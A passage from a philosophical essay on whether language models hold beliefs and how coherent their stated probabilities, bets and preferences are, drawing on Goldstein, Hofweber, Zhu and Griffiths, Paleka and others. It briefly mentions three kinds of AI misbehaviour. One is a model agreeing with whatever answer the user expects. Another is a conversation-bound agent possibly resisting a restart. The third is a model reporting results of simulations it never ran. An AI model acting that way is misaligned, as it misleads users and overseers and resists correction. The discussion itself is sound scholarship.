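Chatbots are also fine-tuned, in part on answers that human raters have scored. If raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states survive fine-tuning partly because they contribute to truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues argue that truth can thereby become part of the standard for those states, which can then be beliefs. They suggest that a camera properly connected to the model, or training text that developers selected for being true, could have the same effect. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough,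 because the standard depends on what the states are for.

Raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Suppose they score answers to 100 questions and are wrong about 5 of them. A model whose states track the truth will satisfy them on 95 questions, while one whose states track the raters' opinions will satisfy them on all 100. Raters also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant, which can favour a simple false answer over a complicated true one.

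Hofweber and colleagues note that mistaken raters pose a problem similar to one in human perception, since we see only how things appear. The comparison helps them less than it seems to. A person can take hold of a stick that looks bent in water and find that it is straight, but a model that learns a rater's mistake gets no such correction during the rating.

Their step is safer when the reward does not depend on anyone's opinion. If a computer checks the answers to arithmetic problems, a state that leads to wrong answers lowers the reward even if every human finds those answers plausible. A model might therefore have beliefs about arithmetic, while its states about medieval history are shaped mainly by what raters think about the subject. Hofweber and colleagues describe whole models as fine-tuned for truthfulness, but it may make more sense to decide this subject by subject.

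Millière and Buckner describe a related argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière about how a model could represent the world at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to fine-tuning, which can select internal states because they contribute to factually accurate answers. On their account, a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world, because representation depends on whether the learning process selected states for getting the world right.

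### Why should a model trained on contradictions be coherent?

A model with beliefs might still owe no coherence. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, whereas a model learns from text that is full of them, so a model that captured its text faithfully would be incoherent. This can happen even if no author ever contradicts himself, as DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* explains using the "discursive dilemma", a problem from the theory of voting. Suppose three people review a restaurant:

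| | The food is good | The service is good | Both are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent. But a model that adopted the majority view on each point would hold that the food is good and that the service is good, while denying that both are good.

Hofweber and colleagues accept that a pure text predictor has no obligation to avoid this. But a model whose beliefs are held to a standard of truth does have reason to avoid it, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. For credences, they rely on Joyce's accuracy argument, which would give a truthful model the same reason to be coherent that Nora has. Kolodny's reply to that argument also applies to such a model.

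In practice, the two stages of training conflict. When a model contradicts itself, it may be failing to state the truth, or it may be faithfully reproducing inconsistencies in its training text. To tell which, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models on text whose inconsistency researchers control. They report that in one such model, from 2024, the internal probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in the text, and they take this largely as a sign that rational norms are effective. This is weak evidence, because a model that had simply learned its text would presumably show the same pattern.

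They also deny that norms for changing beliefs, such as conditionalisation, apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. This seems too strict. If a user pastes a weather forecast into a conversation, the forecast can affect what the model later says about rain, and it is natural to treat the forecast as evidence.

### Reading credences from token probabilities

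To apply probabilistic coherence to a model, we need to know its credences, and token probabilities are not credences as they stand. Hofweber and colleagues derive credences from them by asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and examining the probabilities of its possible replies.

The probability of "yes" alone would be too low a figure, because the model might also agree by saying "sure" or "indeed". They therefore add up the probabilities of all the assenting replies. That total is still too low if the model might dodge the question, so they compare assent only with dissent:

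as(p) = total probability of assenting replies

ds(p) = total probability of dissenting replies

credence in p = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose p is the claim that it will rain in Paris tomorrow. The model gives a probability of 0.6 to assenting replies, 0.2 to dissenting ones and 0.2 to others, such as "I can't predict the weather". Its credence in rain is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

The formula allows the model to be incoherent. To find its credence that it will not rain, we have to ask it a separate question, "Is it the case that it will not rain in Paris tomorrow?" If that credence is 0.35, the model's two credences add up to 1.1, and it is as incoherent as Nora.

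Hofweber and colleagues point out that the formula captures only "revealed" belief. If a model answers contrary to what it believes, the credence calculated from its replies will be wrong. They doubt that we can yet make sense of such lying, because we would need a way to identify the model's beliefs apart from the text it produces.

The formula has other difficulties. A person who is 75 per cent sure of rain, if asked for a plain yes or no, would probably say "yes" every time rather than three times out of four. If a model did the same, the formula would give it a credence of 1. A model might also reply "probably", but Hofweber and colleagues exclude replies that comment on the speaker's own confidence, so that they can check separately whether such comments match the credence. A cautious model's measured credence could then depend on the tiny probability it gives to a plain "yes" or "no".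 When a model reasons before answering, its probabilities just after the question may also differ greatly from those at the end of its reasoning.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, add that probabilities depend on temperature, a setting that the user chooses. The model gives each token a score x, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

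probability of token k = e^(xₖ/T) / (sum of e^(x/T) over all tokens)

Suppose a model is three times as likely to answer "yes" as "no" when the temperature, T, is 1. This gives a credence of 0.75 if we ignore other replies. At T = 0.5, "yes" is nine times as likely and the credence is 0.9. At T = 2, it is about 1.7 times as likely and the credence is 0.63. The model's parameters are the same in all three cases.

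Keeling and Street accept that the temperature developers use in training, typically 1, is a reasonable choice. They are more troubled that no one has explained why token probabilities should reveal degrees of belief in claims. The philosopher Simon Goldstein denies that token probabilities play the role of belief. Keeling and Street also doubt other methods, such as asking the model how confident it is or counting how often it repeats an answer. They think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive.

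### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Another approach bypasses the model's replies. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program that takes the model's internal activity as it processes a sentence and classifies the sentence as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that the state it finds should meet before we call it belief-like:

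- Accuracy: it is mostly correct on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it is consistent or obeys the probability axioms, stays the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extends to combinations such as "p and q".
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

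Each standard is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. An accurate probe may have found some property other than truth, since the true sentences on any list of well-known facts are also likely to be those that most Westerners believe or that are easy to confirm online. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that had scored over 80 per cent on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Coherence alone does not help much to distinguish truth from these other properties, since what most Westerners believe may be fairly coherent too.

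To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers alter that state and see whether the model's answers get worse in the expected way. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If we push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation.

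*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard 2026) applied all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing the states reliably changed behaviour. Probes trained on varied data also worked across subjects. Coherence, the standard that matters most here, was only moderate. The results are still a considerable advance on the fragile probes of 2023.

### Having beliefs takes some coherence

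Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a norm for beliefs that a model already has, but Herrmann and Levinstein think a model must be coherent to some degree to have beliefs at all. The idea goes back to interpretationism, associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. As Lederman and Mahowald state it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), a system has beliefs, desires and intentions roughly if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. This hypothesis explains what people do but doesn't help us understand apples. Lederman and Mahowald think it also helps explain how language models introduce new names, for example for parts of a picture they have drawn in keyboard characters. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the same view to a software agent that plans a Valentine's Day party.

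According to interpretationism, a model must be somewhat coherent to have beliefs at all. Suppose we ask a model in 100 different ways whether seven is larger than two. If it answers "yes" 97 times, we can attribute the belief and treat the other three answers as lapses. If it answers "yes" and "no" at random, attributing a belief about the two numbers would not help us predict its next answer. An interpretationist would say that the model has no belief on the matter, so it cannot be irrational about it.

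In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on this view. They gave nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case, the models received 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet.

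Smolin and Wilder supposed that one number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers as the model's degree of belief. They modelled the chance that it takes a particular action as

log-odds of the action = a + b × log-odds of z

where a and b depend on the prompt and b is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. If the hypothesis is right, an observer should be able to estimate z from some of the answers and predict the rest. For the most capable models, such predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would manage 50. They were much worse for weaker models. A second hidden number did not improve them. For the best models, a single stated probability gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive benefit of all the other answers, which should ease some of Keeling and Street's worries about asking a model directly.

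These are impressive results for interpretationists, but a simple formula for kidney risk would also pass the kidney test, because all its recommendations would depend on one number. The experiment also examined one claim at a time, so it could not show whether a model's beliefs about related claims cohere. Smolin and Wilder do not claim to have settled whether predictable behaviour amounts to belief. Nobody seems to have published a run of their test on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

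Beliefs that predict behaviour well may still be easy to dislodge. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models have core beliefs, the commitments around which people build their picture of the world and which usually resist debunking. They used branching hostile dialogues to challenge models on science, history, geography, biology and mathematics. Their findings counted against attributing core beliefs to the models under the conditions they tested.

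Philosophers disagree about how much this establishes. Millière and Buckner describe sceptics who think talk of a model's beliefs is a category mistake, and others who accept it as a useful fiction. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. According to the survey, they find good evidence for representations but think it debatable whether these are full beliefs, partly because models' answers vary so much with the prompt. David Chalmers suggests looking for "generalized" attitudes that need not share every feature of human ones. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go furthest, arguing that models plainly answer questions and that answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions.

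### When odd behaviour is not irrational

Social scientists face a similar problem when a practice in another culture makes no sense to them. They can look for unfamiliar beliefs that would make it reasonable, call it irrational, or explain it without appealing to reasons. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, ask how such impressive models can behave in ways that seem so irrational. They recommend borrowing pragmatic and pluralist approaches from the social sciences to decide when behaviour is better explained in non-rational terms.

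Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia nine times and Sydney once. The random choice of tokens fully explains the wrong answer, as a slip of the tongue might explain a person's, so we don't need to say that the model's belief wavered. Now suppose it says "Sydney" whenever the user seems to expect that answer. Randomness doesn't explain this pattern, but we can predict new cases by supposing that the model aims to agree with people. Because the same wrong answer may have different explanations, a single contradiction is poor evidence of irrationality. It is better to look for a pattern and ask whether attributing beliefs and aims to the model helps predict it.

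### Whose beliefs have to fit together?

Coherence is a relation among one agent's attitudes, and with language models it is unclear what the agent is. It could be the model (a fixed set of parameters) or an instance (the model together with the text of one conversation). Some philosophers suggest something in between, such as a character the model plays across many conversations.

Smolin and Wilder examined the difference between models and instances using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about a case five separate times, and after each piece of reasoning they asked it several times for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Instances of the same model still resembled one another, since answers from one usually helped to predict the decisions of another.

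Two instances of a language model might put the same patient's chance of kidney disease at 0.4 and 0.7. If each instance has its own beliefs, they may be like two doctors who trained together and disagree about a case, and neither has to be incoherent. If the beliefs belong to the model, the two answers conflict. A researcher who asks each question in a fresh conversation is therefore testing for incoherence only if the beliefs belong to something that persists across conversations.

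## Can a next-word predictor be coherent even in principle?

In his 2024 manuscript *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that a language model that answers each question in a fresh conversation will be incoherent, however much text and computing power its developers use. His central idea is that a language model selects an answer because it is a likely continuation of the question, whereas a rational agent selects an action for its expected value. He thinks no amount of training can make the first procedure a substitute for the second.

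The argument has two premises. The semantic premise is that an ideally rational model's token probabilities are consistent with the meaning of sentences. For example, the model should be exactly as likely to answer "yes" to "Is A true?" as to answer "no" to "Is A not true?" Real models sometimes fall short. Researchers found that a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" could not say who the first woman in space was. The problem was much rarer in GPT-4 than in GPT-3, and Goldstein assumes that an ideal model would not have it.

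The uncertainty premise is that a model's token probabilities stay spread over several answers when someone asks it how likely a claim is or which option it prefers.

For example, suppose A and B cannot both be true, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for each. By the semantic premise, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for "A or B". Under greedy selection, it will deny A, deny B and affirm "A or B". Some philosophers would excuse this because they think a rational speaker may assert the most likely answer to each question, even if those answers conflict. Goldstein therefore puts more weight on bets and choices.

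### Likelihoods that do not add up

Suppose again that A and B exclude each other. A model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely they are:

| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. When someone asks how likely A is, the model gives a token probability of 0.4 to "30%" and 0.3 each to "10%" and "20%", so it answers 30% under greedy selection. It similarly answers 40% for B. But P2 and P3 both assign 30% to "A or B", so "30%" gets a token probability of 0.6 and beats "70%". The model's answers are 30%, 40% and 30%, although the first two should add up to the third.

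Goldstein turns these answers into a Dutch book by using a prompt about a casino to ask the model at what price it would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 100 dollars if a claim is true. At the prices above, the model will buy the bet on A for 30 dollars, buy the bet on B for 40 dollars and sell the bet on "A or B" for 30 dollars, which leaves it 40 dollars down. If either A or B is true, it wins 100 dollars on one bet and owes 100 dollars on another. If neither is true, no bet pays, so it loses 40 dollars in every case. On Andrews's measure of incoherence, L is about 0.13, compared with 0.05 for Nora's credences about rain.

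A person who was unsure which hypothesis gave the true chances would average them:

A: 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%

B: 0.4 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 25%

A or B: 0.4 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.3 × 30% = 46%

These answers are coherent, because an average of coherent probabilities is always coherent. Greedy selection works more like a vote. Different hypotheses can win on different questions, so the selected answers can be incoherent when taken together, as with the three restaurant reviewers.

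The example depends on the weights and probabilities chosen. If one hypothesis had a weight above 0.5, its answer would always be the most probable, and the model's answers would be coherent. If P3 gave B a probability of 15%, P2 and P3 would no longer give the same probability for "A or B", so "70%" would be the most probable answer and the answers would add up. But if we then asked whether the likelihood of "A or B" is either 30% or 35%, the model would output "yes" with a token probability of 0.6, although its separate answers imply 70%. So the incoherence is hard to remove altogether, but it may appear only on carefully chosen questions.

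Sampling makes the individual answers less reliable. In the original example, three independently sampled answers would add up only about 17% of the time. But if we sampled many answers to each question, the means would be 21%, 25% and 46%, the same as the averaging person's answers. The semantic premise guarantees this, so simple software around the model could avoid the Dutch book by asking each question repeatedly and averaging the answers.

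Averaging a model's answers to each phrasing of a claim will not make it coherent if it systematically gives the phrasings different probabilities, because the averages will differ too. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) had already predicted that language models would accept Dutch books, and reported that ChatGPT did so because it failed to recognise that different sentences had the same meaning.

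### Preferences that form a cycle

The second example concerns choices among three actions. The model's token probabilities reflect four possible preference orderings:

| Ordering, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

To find the probability that the model picks A over B, we add up the orderings that rank A higher:

A over B: 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

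B over C: 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

C over A: 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6

(The manuscript's text puts 0.8 of the probability on orderings that favour A over B, but its table gives 0.6.) A greedy model therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it would also pay a little for each exchange, a trader could pump money from it as the travel agent did from Omar. The model's cycle comes from majorities among orderings, whereas Omar's came from majorities among weather, food and cost.

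Goldstein concludes that no system like a language model can become an expected-utility maximiser. If he is right, there is another reason why the prediction that Thornley and Bales criticised is false of these systems. He suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI. That would work only while the AI kept no record of its trades.

### Coherence within one conversation

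Both examples put each question in a separate conversation. If the context already contains the answers 30% for A and 40% for B, a capable model can give 70%, the only answer consistent with them. Goldstein accepts that the architecture doesn't prevent coherence in this case. He distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have the same beliefs in every conversation, from the agent of the context, which exists only in one. His argument is directed at the agent of the model.

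Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, cite the argument and test this contrast. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B (2024), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and Gemma 4 31B (2026) for the probabilities of related future events in 30 scenarios. A model should not, for example, give a film a higher probability of scoring at least 95 per cent on a review site than of scoring at least 90. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, the answers permitted a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and axiom. When they asked them within one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to a single scenario for Gemma. The difference fits the distinction between the two agents, but it doesn't confirm that competing hypotheses explain it, since the models may have missed how the questions were related.

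Even when a model's answers are coherent in this way, they can depend on the order of the questions. Suppose the model in the first example uses greedy selection and keeps its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. If we start with A, it gives 30%, which only P1 supports, and then gives 70% for "A or B". If we start with "A or B", it gives 30%, which leaves P2 and P3, so it must then give 10% or 20% for A. Each conversation is coherent, but neither gives the averages of 21% and 46%. A user looking for the model's best estimate would have no reason to trust one conversation more than the other.

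Resolute choice, as philosophers call it, is a human parallel. Someone with cyclical preferences might choose A over B and B over C, and then stick with A over C because of her earlier choices. Goldstein asks whether such a person has coherent preferences or whether her earlier choices merely override conflicting preferences. A critic could ask the same about an agent of the context.

Its beliefs also end with the conversation. In their later paper, Goldstein and Levinstein consider the idea that models behave unstably because every session produces its own agent, so that the agent in a chess session has the goal of winning and no interest in poetry. They also point out that a session that begins without memory cannot build lasting beliefs. The 2024 manuscript adds the practical worry that an agent of the context might resist a restart because its successor could have different preferences.

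It is harder to count agents when software switches models mid-conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends the view that the individual is one model running one conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers instead proposes "threads", which connect successive models when each takes over the conversation from the last. If one model estimates the probabilities of A and of B, and the next gives a probability for "A or B" that is inconsistent with them, then a single thread is incoherent on Chalmers's proposal, whereas two individuals disagree on the other view.

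### Coherent states inside the network

Perhaps a model's internal states are coherent even when its answers are not. The credences that Hofweber and colleagues derive from token probabilities, or the states that probes find, could be coherent even if the model's stated percentages are inconsistent.

Goldstein objects that these states do not play the role of beliefs. A person's beliefs combine with her desires to determine how attractive each action is, whereas a model's outputs depend on how probable they are as text. Token probabilities cannot measure attractiveness, because the probabilities of exclusive alternatives add, while their values average. If a ticket is equally likely to be for a show worth £10 to you or one worth £20, its expected value is £15, the average of the two. But the probability that it is for one show or the other is the sum of the two probabilities.

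He grants that a network could in principle contain credences and utilities that control its token probabilities. He imagines a person who is trapped inside a language model and can act only by setting those probabilities. He thinks she would still have to accept the losing bets, though she might make their first letters spell "help".

This is the weakest part of the argument. If she can set the token probabilities, she can put nearly all of the probability on "21 dollars" when the casino asks about A, on "25 dollars" for B, and on "46 dollars" for "A or B". Her bets would then be coherent. Only the uncertainty premise rules this out, so internal states don't separately make coherence possible or impossible. Anyone who appeals to internal states still has to show that they influence the model's choices as beliefs would.

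### Giving up a premise

A model could give consistent answers by violating the semantic premise. In the simple case where it denied both A and B, it could treat those two questions as primary and derive its answer about "A or B" from them. It would then assign "no" a probability of 1 for "A or B", instead of 0.2. Under greedy selection, a probability of 0.51 would be enough to produce "no".

This scheme makes the model's predictions less accurate. If the training text often affirms A and often affirms B, it will also often affirm "A or B", and a model that always predicts a denial will make many errors. Developers would also need a way to decide which questions are primary. With three options, a model might choose freely between A and B and between B and C, but its choice between A and C would have to follow from the other two. Goldstein leaves open whether anyone could apply such a scheme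 to a whole language, and says only that training for accurate prediction discourages it.

The alternative is to give up the uncertainty premise. People are usually fairly certain of their own credences, even when they are unsure about the world. A model could similarly be unsure which hypothesis is true, average the hypotheses internally, and then be almost certain that its answer is "21%". This option is much cleaner because the model's token probabilities would still respect the meaning of the sentences.

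Goldstein replies that training discourages such certainty. Text about likelihoods varies as much as text about anything else, and he says developers also penalise extreme predictions. But whatever the penalties, models can be almost certain of the next token after "two plus two equals", and there is no obvious reason they could not be equally certain of "21%" after working it out. The variety of the training text is a better reason to expect uncertainty, but it applies mainly to models that answer immediately and are trained only to predict text.

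### Models that reason and learn from rewards

In reasoning mode, a model can write down the three hypotheses, multiply each likelihood by its weight and add the results. Its probability may be spread over many possible first words, but once it has written "12 + 3 + 6 =", almost all of the probability can be on "21". It still selects every token the same way, so Goldstein is right that the architecture has not changed, but it no longer selects an estimate by a vote among hypotheses.

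Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, also weakens the case for the uncertainty premise. Suppose 40% of writers give A a 30% probability, and the rest are evenly split between 10% and 20%. A text predictor minimises its error by matching those proportions. But suppose developers instead score the model by the squared error of its forecasts, and A happens 21% of the time. Always answering 21% gives an average error of 0.166, always answering 30% gives 0.174, and sampling from the writers' answers gives about 0.173. The reward therefore favours always answering 21%, which is the average of the writers' answers. Developers often also penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which preserves some of the spread in its answers.

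The argument is still somewhat relevant to reasoning models. Smolin and Wilder's experiment showed that a model's answer can depend heavily on which reasoning came before it. If the model considers different hypotheses when reasoning about A than when reasoning about "A or B", its final answers can clash even though it is certain of each. To be exactly coherent across conversations, it would have to reach compatible conclusions every time.

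Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested almost exactly the averaging that the argument says next-word prediction cannot imitate. In one problem, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them may be careful or careless. The correct chances are 0.258 that this source is careful, 0.114 that the plant closes if it is, and 0.374 that the plant closes if it is not. The overall chance of closure should therefore be

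0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

In an October 2026 study, Potash had each model give each number in a separate conversation, then compared each model's direct estimate with the average implied by its other answers. The mean difference was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The other models (DeepSeek V4-Pro, Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5) did less well. On the simplest problems, which stated every number, all seven were nearly exact. This is strong evidence that a model can avoid serious incoherence across separate conversations, though small gaps are compatible with the manuscript's title, which concerns ideal rationality.

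Averaging repeated answers would not have removed the substantial inconsistencies in Haiku, Gemini and DeepSeek, because those inconsistencies persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence either.

Filbry and colleagues tested three open models (two versions of Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.6) on an invented task of identifying proteins from measurements. The models' probability updates were poor with reasoning turned off and almost exact with it on. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up results for simulations it had not run, but it came close to the right probabilities once it could run code. Nobody seems to have published a test of the argument on Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, or a full philosophical reply to it.

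### Varied answers as noisy choices

Economists have long had to deal with people who choose differently when they face the same options twice. They often suppose that each option has a fixed utility plus a random element that changes from one occasion to the next. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that the standard rule for sampling a token has exactly this form:

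utility of option i on one occasion = uᵢ + T × εᵢ

Here uᵢ is the score the model gives to the token for option i, T is the temperature, and εᵢ is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve. The model chooses the option with the highest total. So the scores can be utilities, even though the token probabilities computed from them cannot.

Suppose the model scores A slightly higher than B, so that it picks A 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. We can attribute its choices of B to noise without supposing that it ever ranks B above A.

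This defence fails for the model with the cycle, because no fixed utilities fit its choices. If A, B and C had the same utilities in every question, the odds would multiply. The model favours A over B by 1.5 to 1 and B over C by 1.5 to 1, so it should favour A over C by 2.25 to 1 and pick A about 69 per cent of the time. In the example it picks A only 40 per cent of the time.

But fixed scores do refute a stronger claim in the manuscript, that a model will have a cycle somewhere as long as it spreads its probability over enough orderings. Suppose the model does pick A over C 69 per cent of the time, as the fixed scores imply. The noise then spreads its probability over all six orderings:

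| Ordering, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.28 |
| A, C, B | 0.19 |
| B, A, C | 0.22 |
| B, C, A | 0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.13 |
| C, B, A | 0.08 |

Both premises hold, because the model is uncertain and its answers to all three questions reflect the same set of orderings. Yet under greedy selection it always prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. Its preferences are likewise transitive for any number of options with fixed scores. Uncertainty about preferences can therefore lead to cycles but does not have to. Goldstein mentions this kind of noisy-choice model in a footnote and leaves it for future work.

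The example also suggests that researchers testing for cycles should estimate how often a model picks each option in each pair, rather than count cycles in single answers. If we sampled one answer to each of the three questions, this model would appear to have cyclical preferences about 22 per cent of the time, purely because of noise. The model with a genuine cycle would do so about 28 per cent of the time, so counting cycles would hardly distinguish the two.

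Noise can explain only differences between answers to the same prompt. The scores themselves can change with the wording or layout of the prompt, and Buchanan and Foster stress that stable preferences do not follow from the architecture. They had twelve models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, choose between investments by outputting a single token. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, but moving an investment to another place in the list could change the utility a model seemed to assign to it. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Lowering the temperature would not remove either effect, because both are in the scores.

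## How coherent are the beliefs that language models express?

Researchers can test a model's answers for coherence without knowing which ones are correct. They ask the model logically related questions, each in a fresh conversation so that no answer can influence another, and compare the replies. This is especially useful for questions whose answers nobody can check yet, such as those about events in 2028.

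Yes-or-no answers are easy to compare but don't show how confident the model is, so most studies ask for a probability in words or figures. Others read token probabilities, which are exact but depend on how the question prompts the model to continue. A model that is incoherent on one of these measures may be less so on another. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in early rounds of games, models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than their stated beliefs did.

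### Human-like errors in stated probabilities

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, ran an influential early test. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as rainy weather and cold weather on a random day in England. For each pair they asked for the probability of each event, of both, of at least one, and of one without the other. They then combined the answers in sums that should come to zero, including these two:

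P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0

People's answers usually satisfy the first equation on average but give too high a value in the second. The models' answers had the same pattern. Larger models' values were closer to zero, though no model was fully coherent.

A pull towards 0.5 would explain this. Suppose someone has coherent underlying credences of 0.3 in rain, 0.3 in cold, 0.1 in both and 0.5 in at least one. When asked, she moves each figure a fifth of the way towards 0.5. She reports 0.34, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.5, and the first sum is still zero, because the 0.04 added to each of the first two figures cancels the 0.08 added to the third. For "cold but not rainy" she reports 0.26 instead of 0.2, so the second sum is 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.5 = 0.1. She would therefore satisfy the first equation even though most of her answers differ from her underlying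 credences.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training on next-word prediction leads models to answer as if they combined a small sample of imagined cases with a prior expectation near the middle. They concede that a rival theory, in which random noise distorts each judgment, also fits the main patterns. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would produce the same pattern in its most extreme form, with a second sum of 0.5.

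### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied the method on a larger scale. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, had GPT-4o write logically related ones, and asked eight models from 2024 each question separately. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The table gives failure rates on five of their ten checks for o1-mini, a reasoning model they considered one of the best at the time.

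| Check | What coherence requires | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | P has the same probability in other words | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as probable as P | 27% | 18% |
| Conjunction | "P and Q" stays within the limits that P and Q set | 24% | 23% |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 66% |

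The checks with lower failure rates leave a range of acceptable answers, while the others demand an exact match. Paleka and colleagues therefore needed a measure of how bad a mismatch is. They imagine a market for each question in which the model's forecast is the opening price. A trader may move the price, and he earns more the closer he brings it to the truth. The "arbitrage" score is the largest profit he can guarantee whatever happens. If the model gives a claim probability p and its negation probability q, then:

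score = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Suppose a model gives a 0.5 chance that a law will pass and a 0.6 chance that it will not. The trader moves the first price to about 0.45 and the second to about 0.55, and gains about 0.01 whether or not the law passes. Paleka and colleagues count a guaranteed gain of 0.01 or more as a failure.

On Andrews's measure of incoherence, L is 0.05 in this case. It is also 0.05 for a model that gives 0.89 and 0.01, because the sum of those figures differs from 1 by the same amount. The arbitrage score for the second model is nearly six times higher. The higher score seems right for many purposes, because the model's first answer implies an 11 per cent chance that the law will fail, while its second answer gives that chance as 1 per cent.

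More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts. Across models, its correlation with inconsistency on the conditional check was 0.92 for market questions and 0.71 for news questions. The correlations for other checks were much weaker, and for negation they were 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. With all ten checks combined, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49, only slightly higher than the Brier score's correlations with errors on a general-knowledge exam, 0.55 and 0.38, so the link between consistency and accuracy may simply reflect better models doing better at everything.

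Potash's October 2026 test is more informative on this point because it compares answers from the same model. In all seven models, the further an answer was from the figure that the model's other answers implied, the further it tended to be from the truth. Badly inconsistent answers had about two to five times the error of consistent ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since two very different estimates of one quantity cannot both be accurate. Inconsistency alone also isn't enough to determine which estimate to trust. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was badly inconsistent, the implied figure was closer to the truth than the model's answer 64 per cent of the time, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 this was true only 28 per cent of the time.

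Paleka and colleagues tested whether reducing the inconsistency in GPT-4o mini's forecasts would also reduce their error. Their program asked the model a question and a related one, treated the answers as prices, and worked out where a trader exploiting any inconsistency would move them. It then returned the new price for the original question as its forecast. The forecasts became more consistent on the check the program used, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

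This is consistent with de Finetti's theorem that, for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set always has a smaller total error. If the law passes, moving the first forecast from 0.5 to 0.45 makes it worse, while moving the forecast that the law will not pass from 0.6 to 0.55 improves it by slightly more. The total error falls, but the program returns only the first forecast. A model can also pass a few coherence checks without being coherent overall, since one that answered 50 per cent to every question would pass both negation and paraphrase.

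### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

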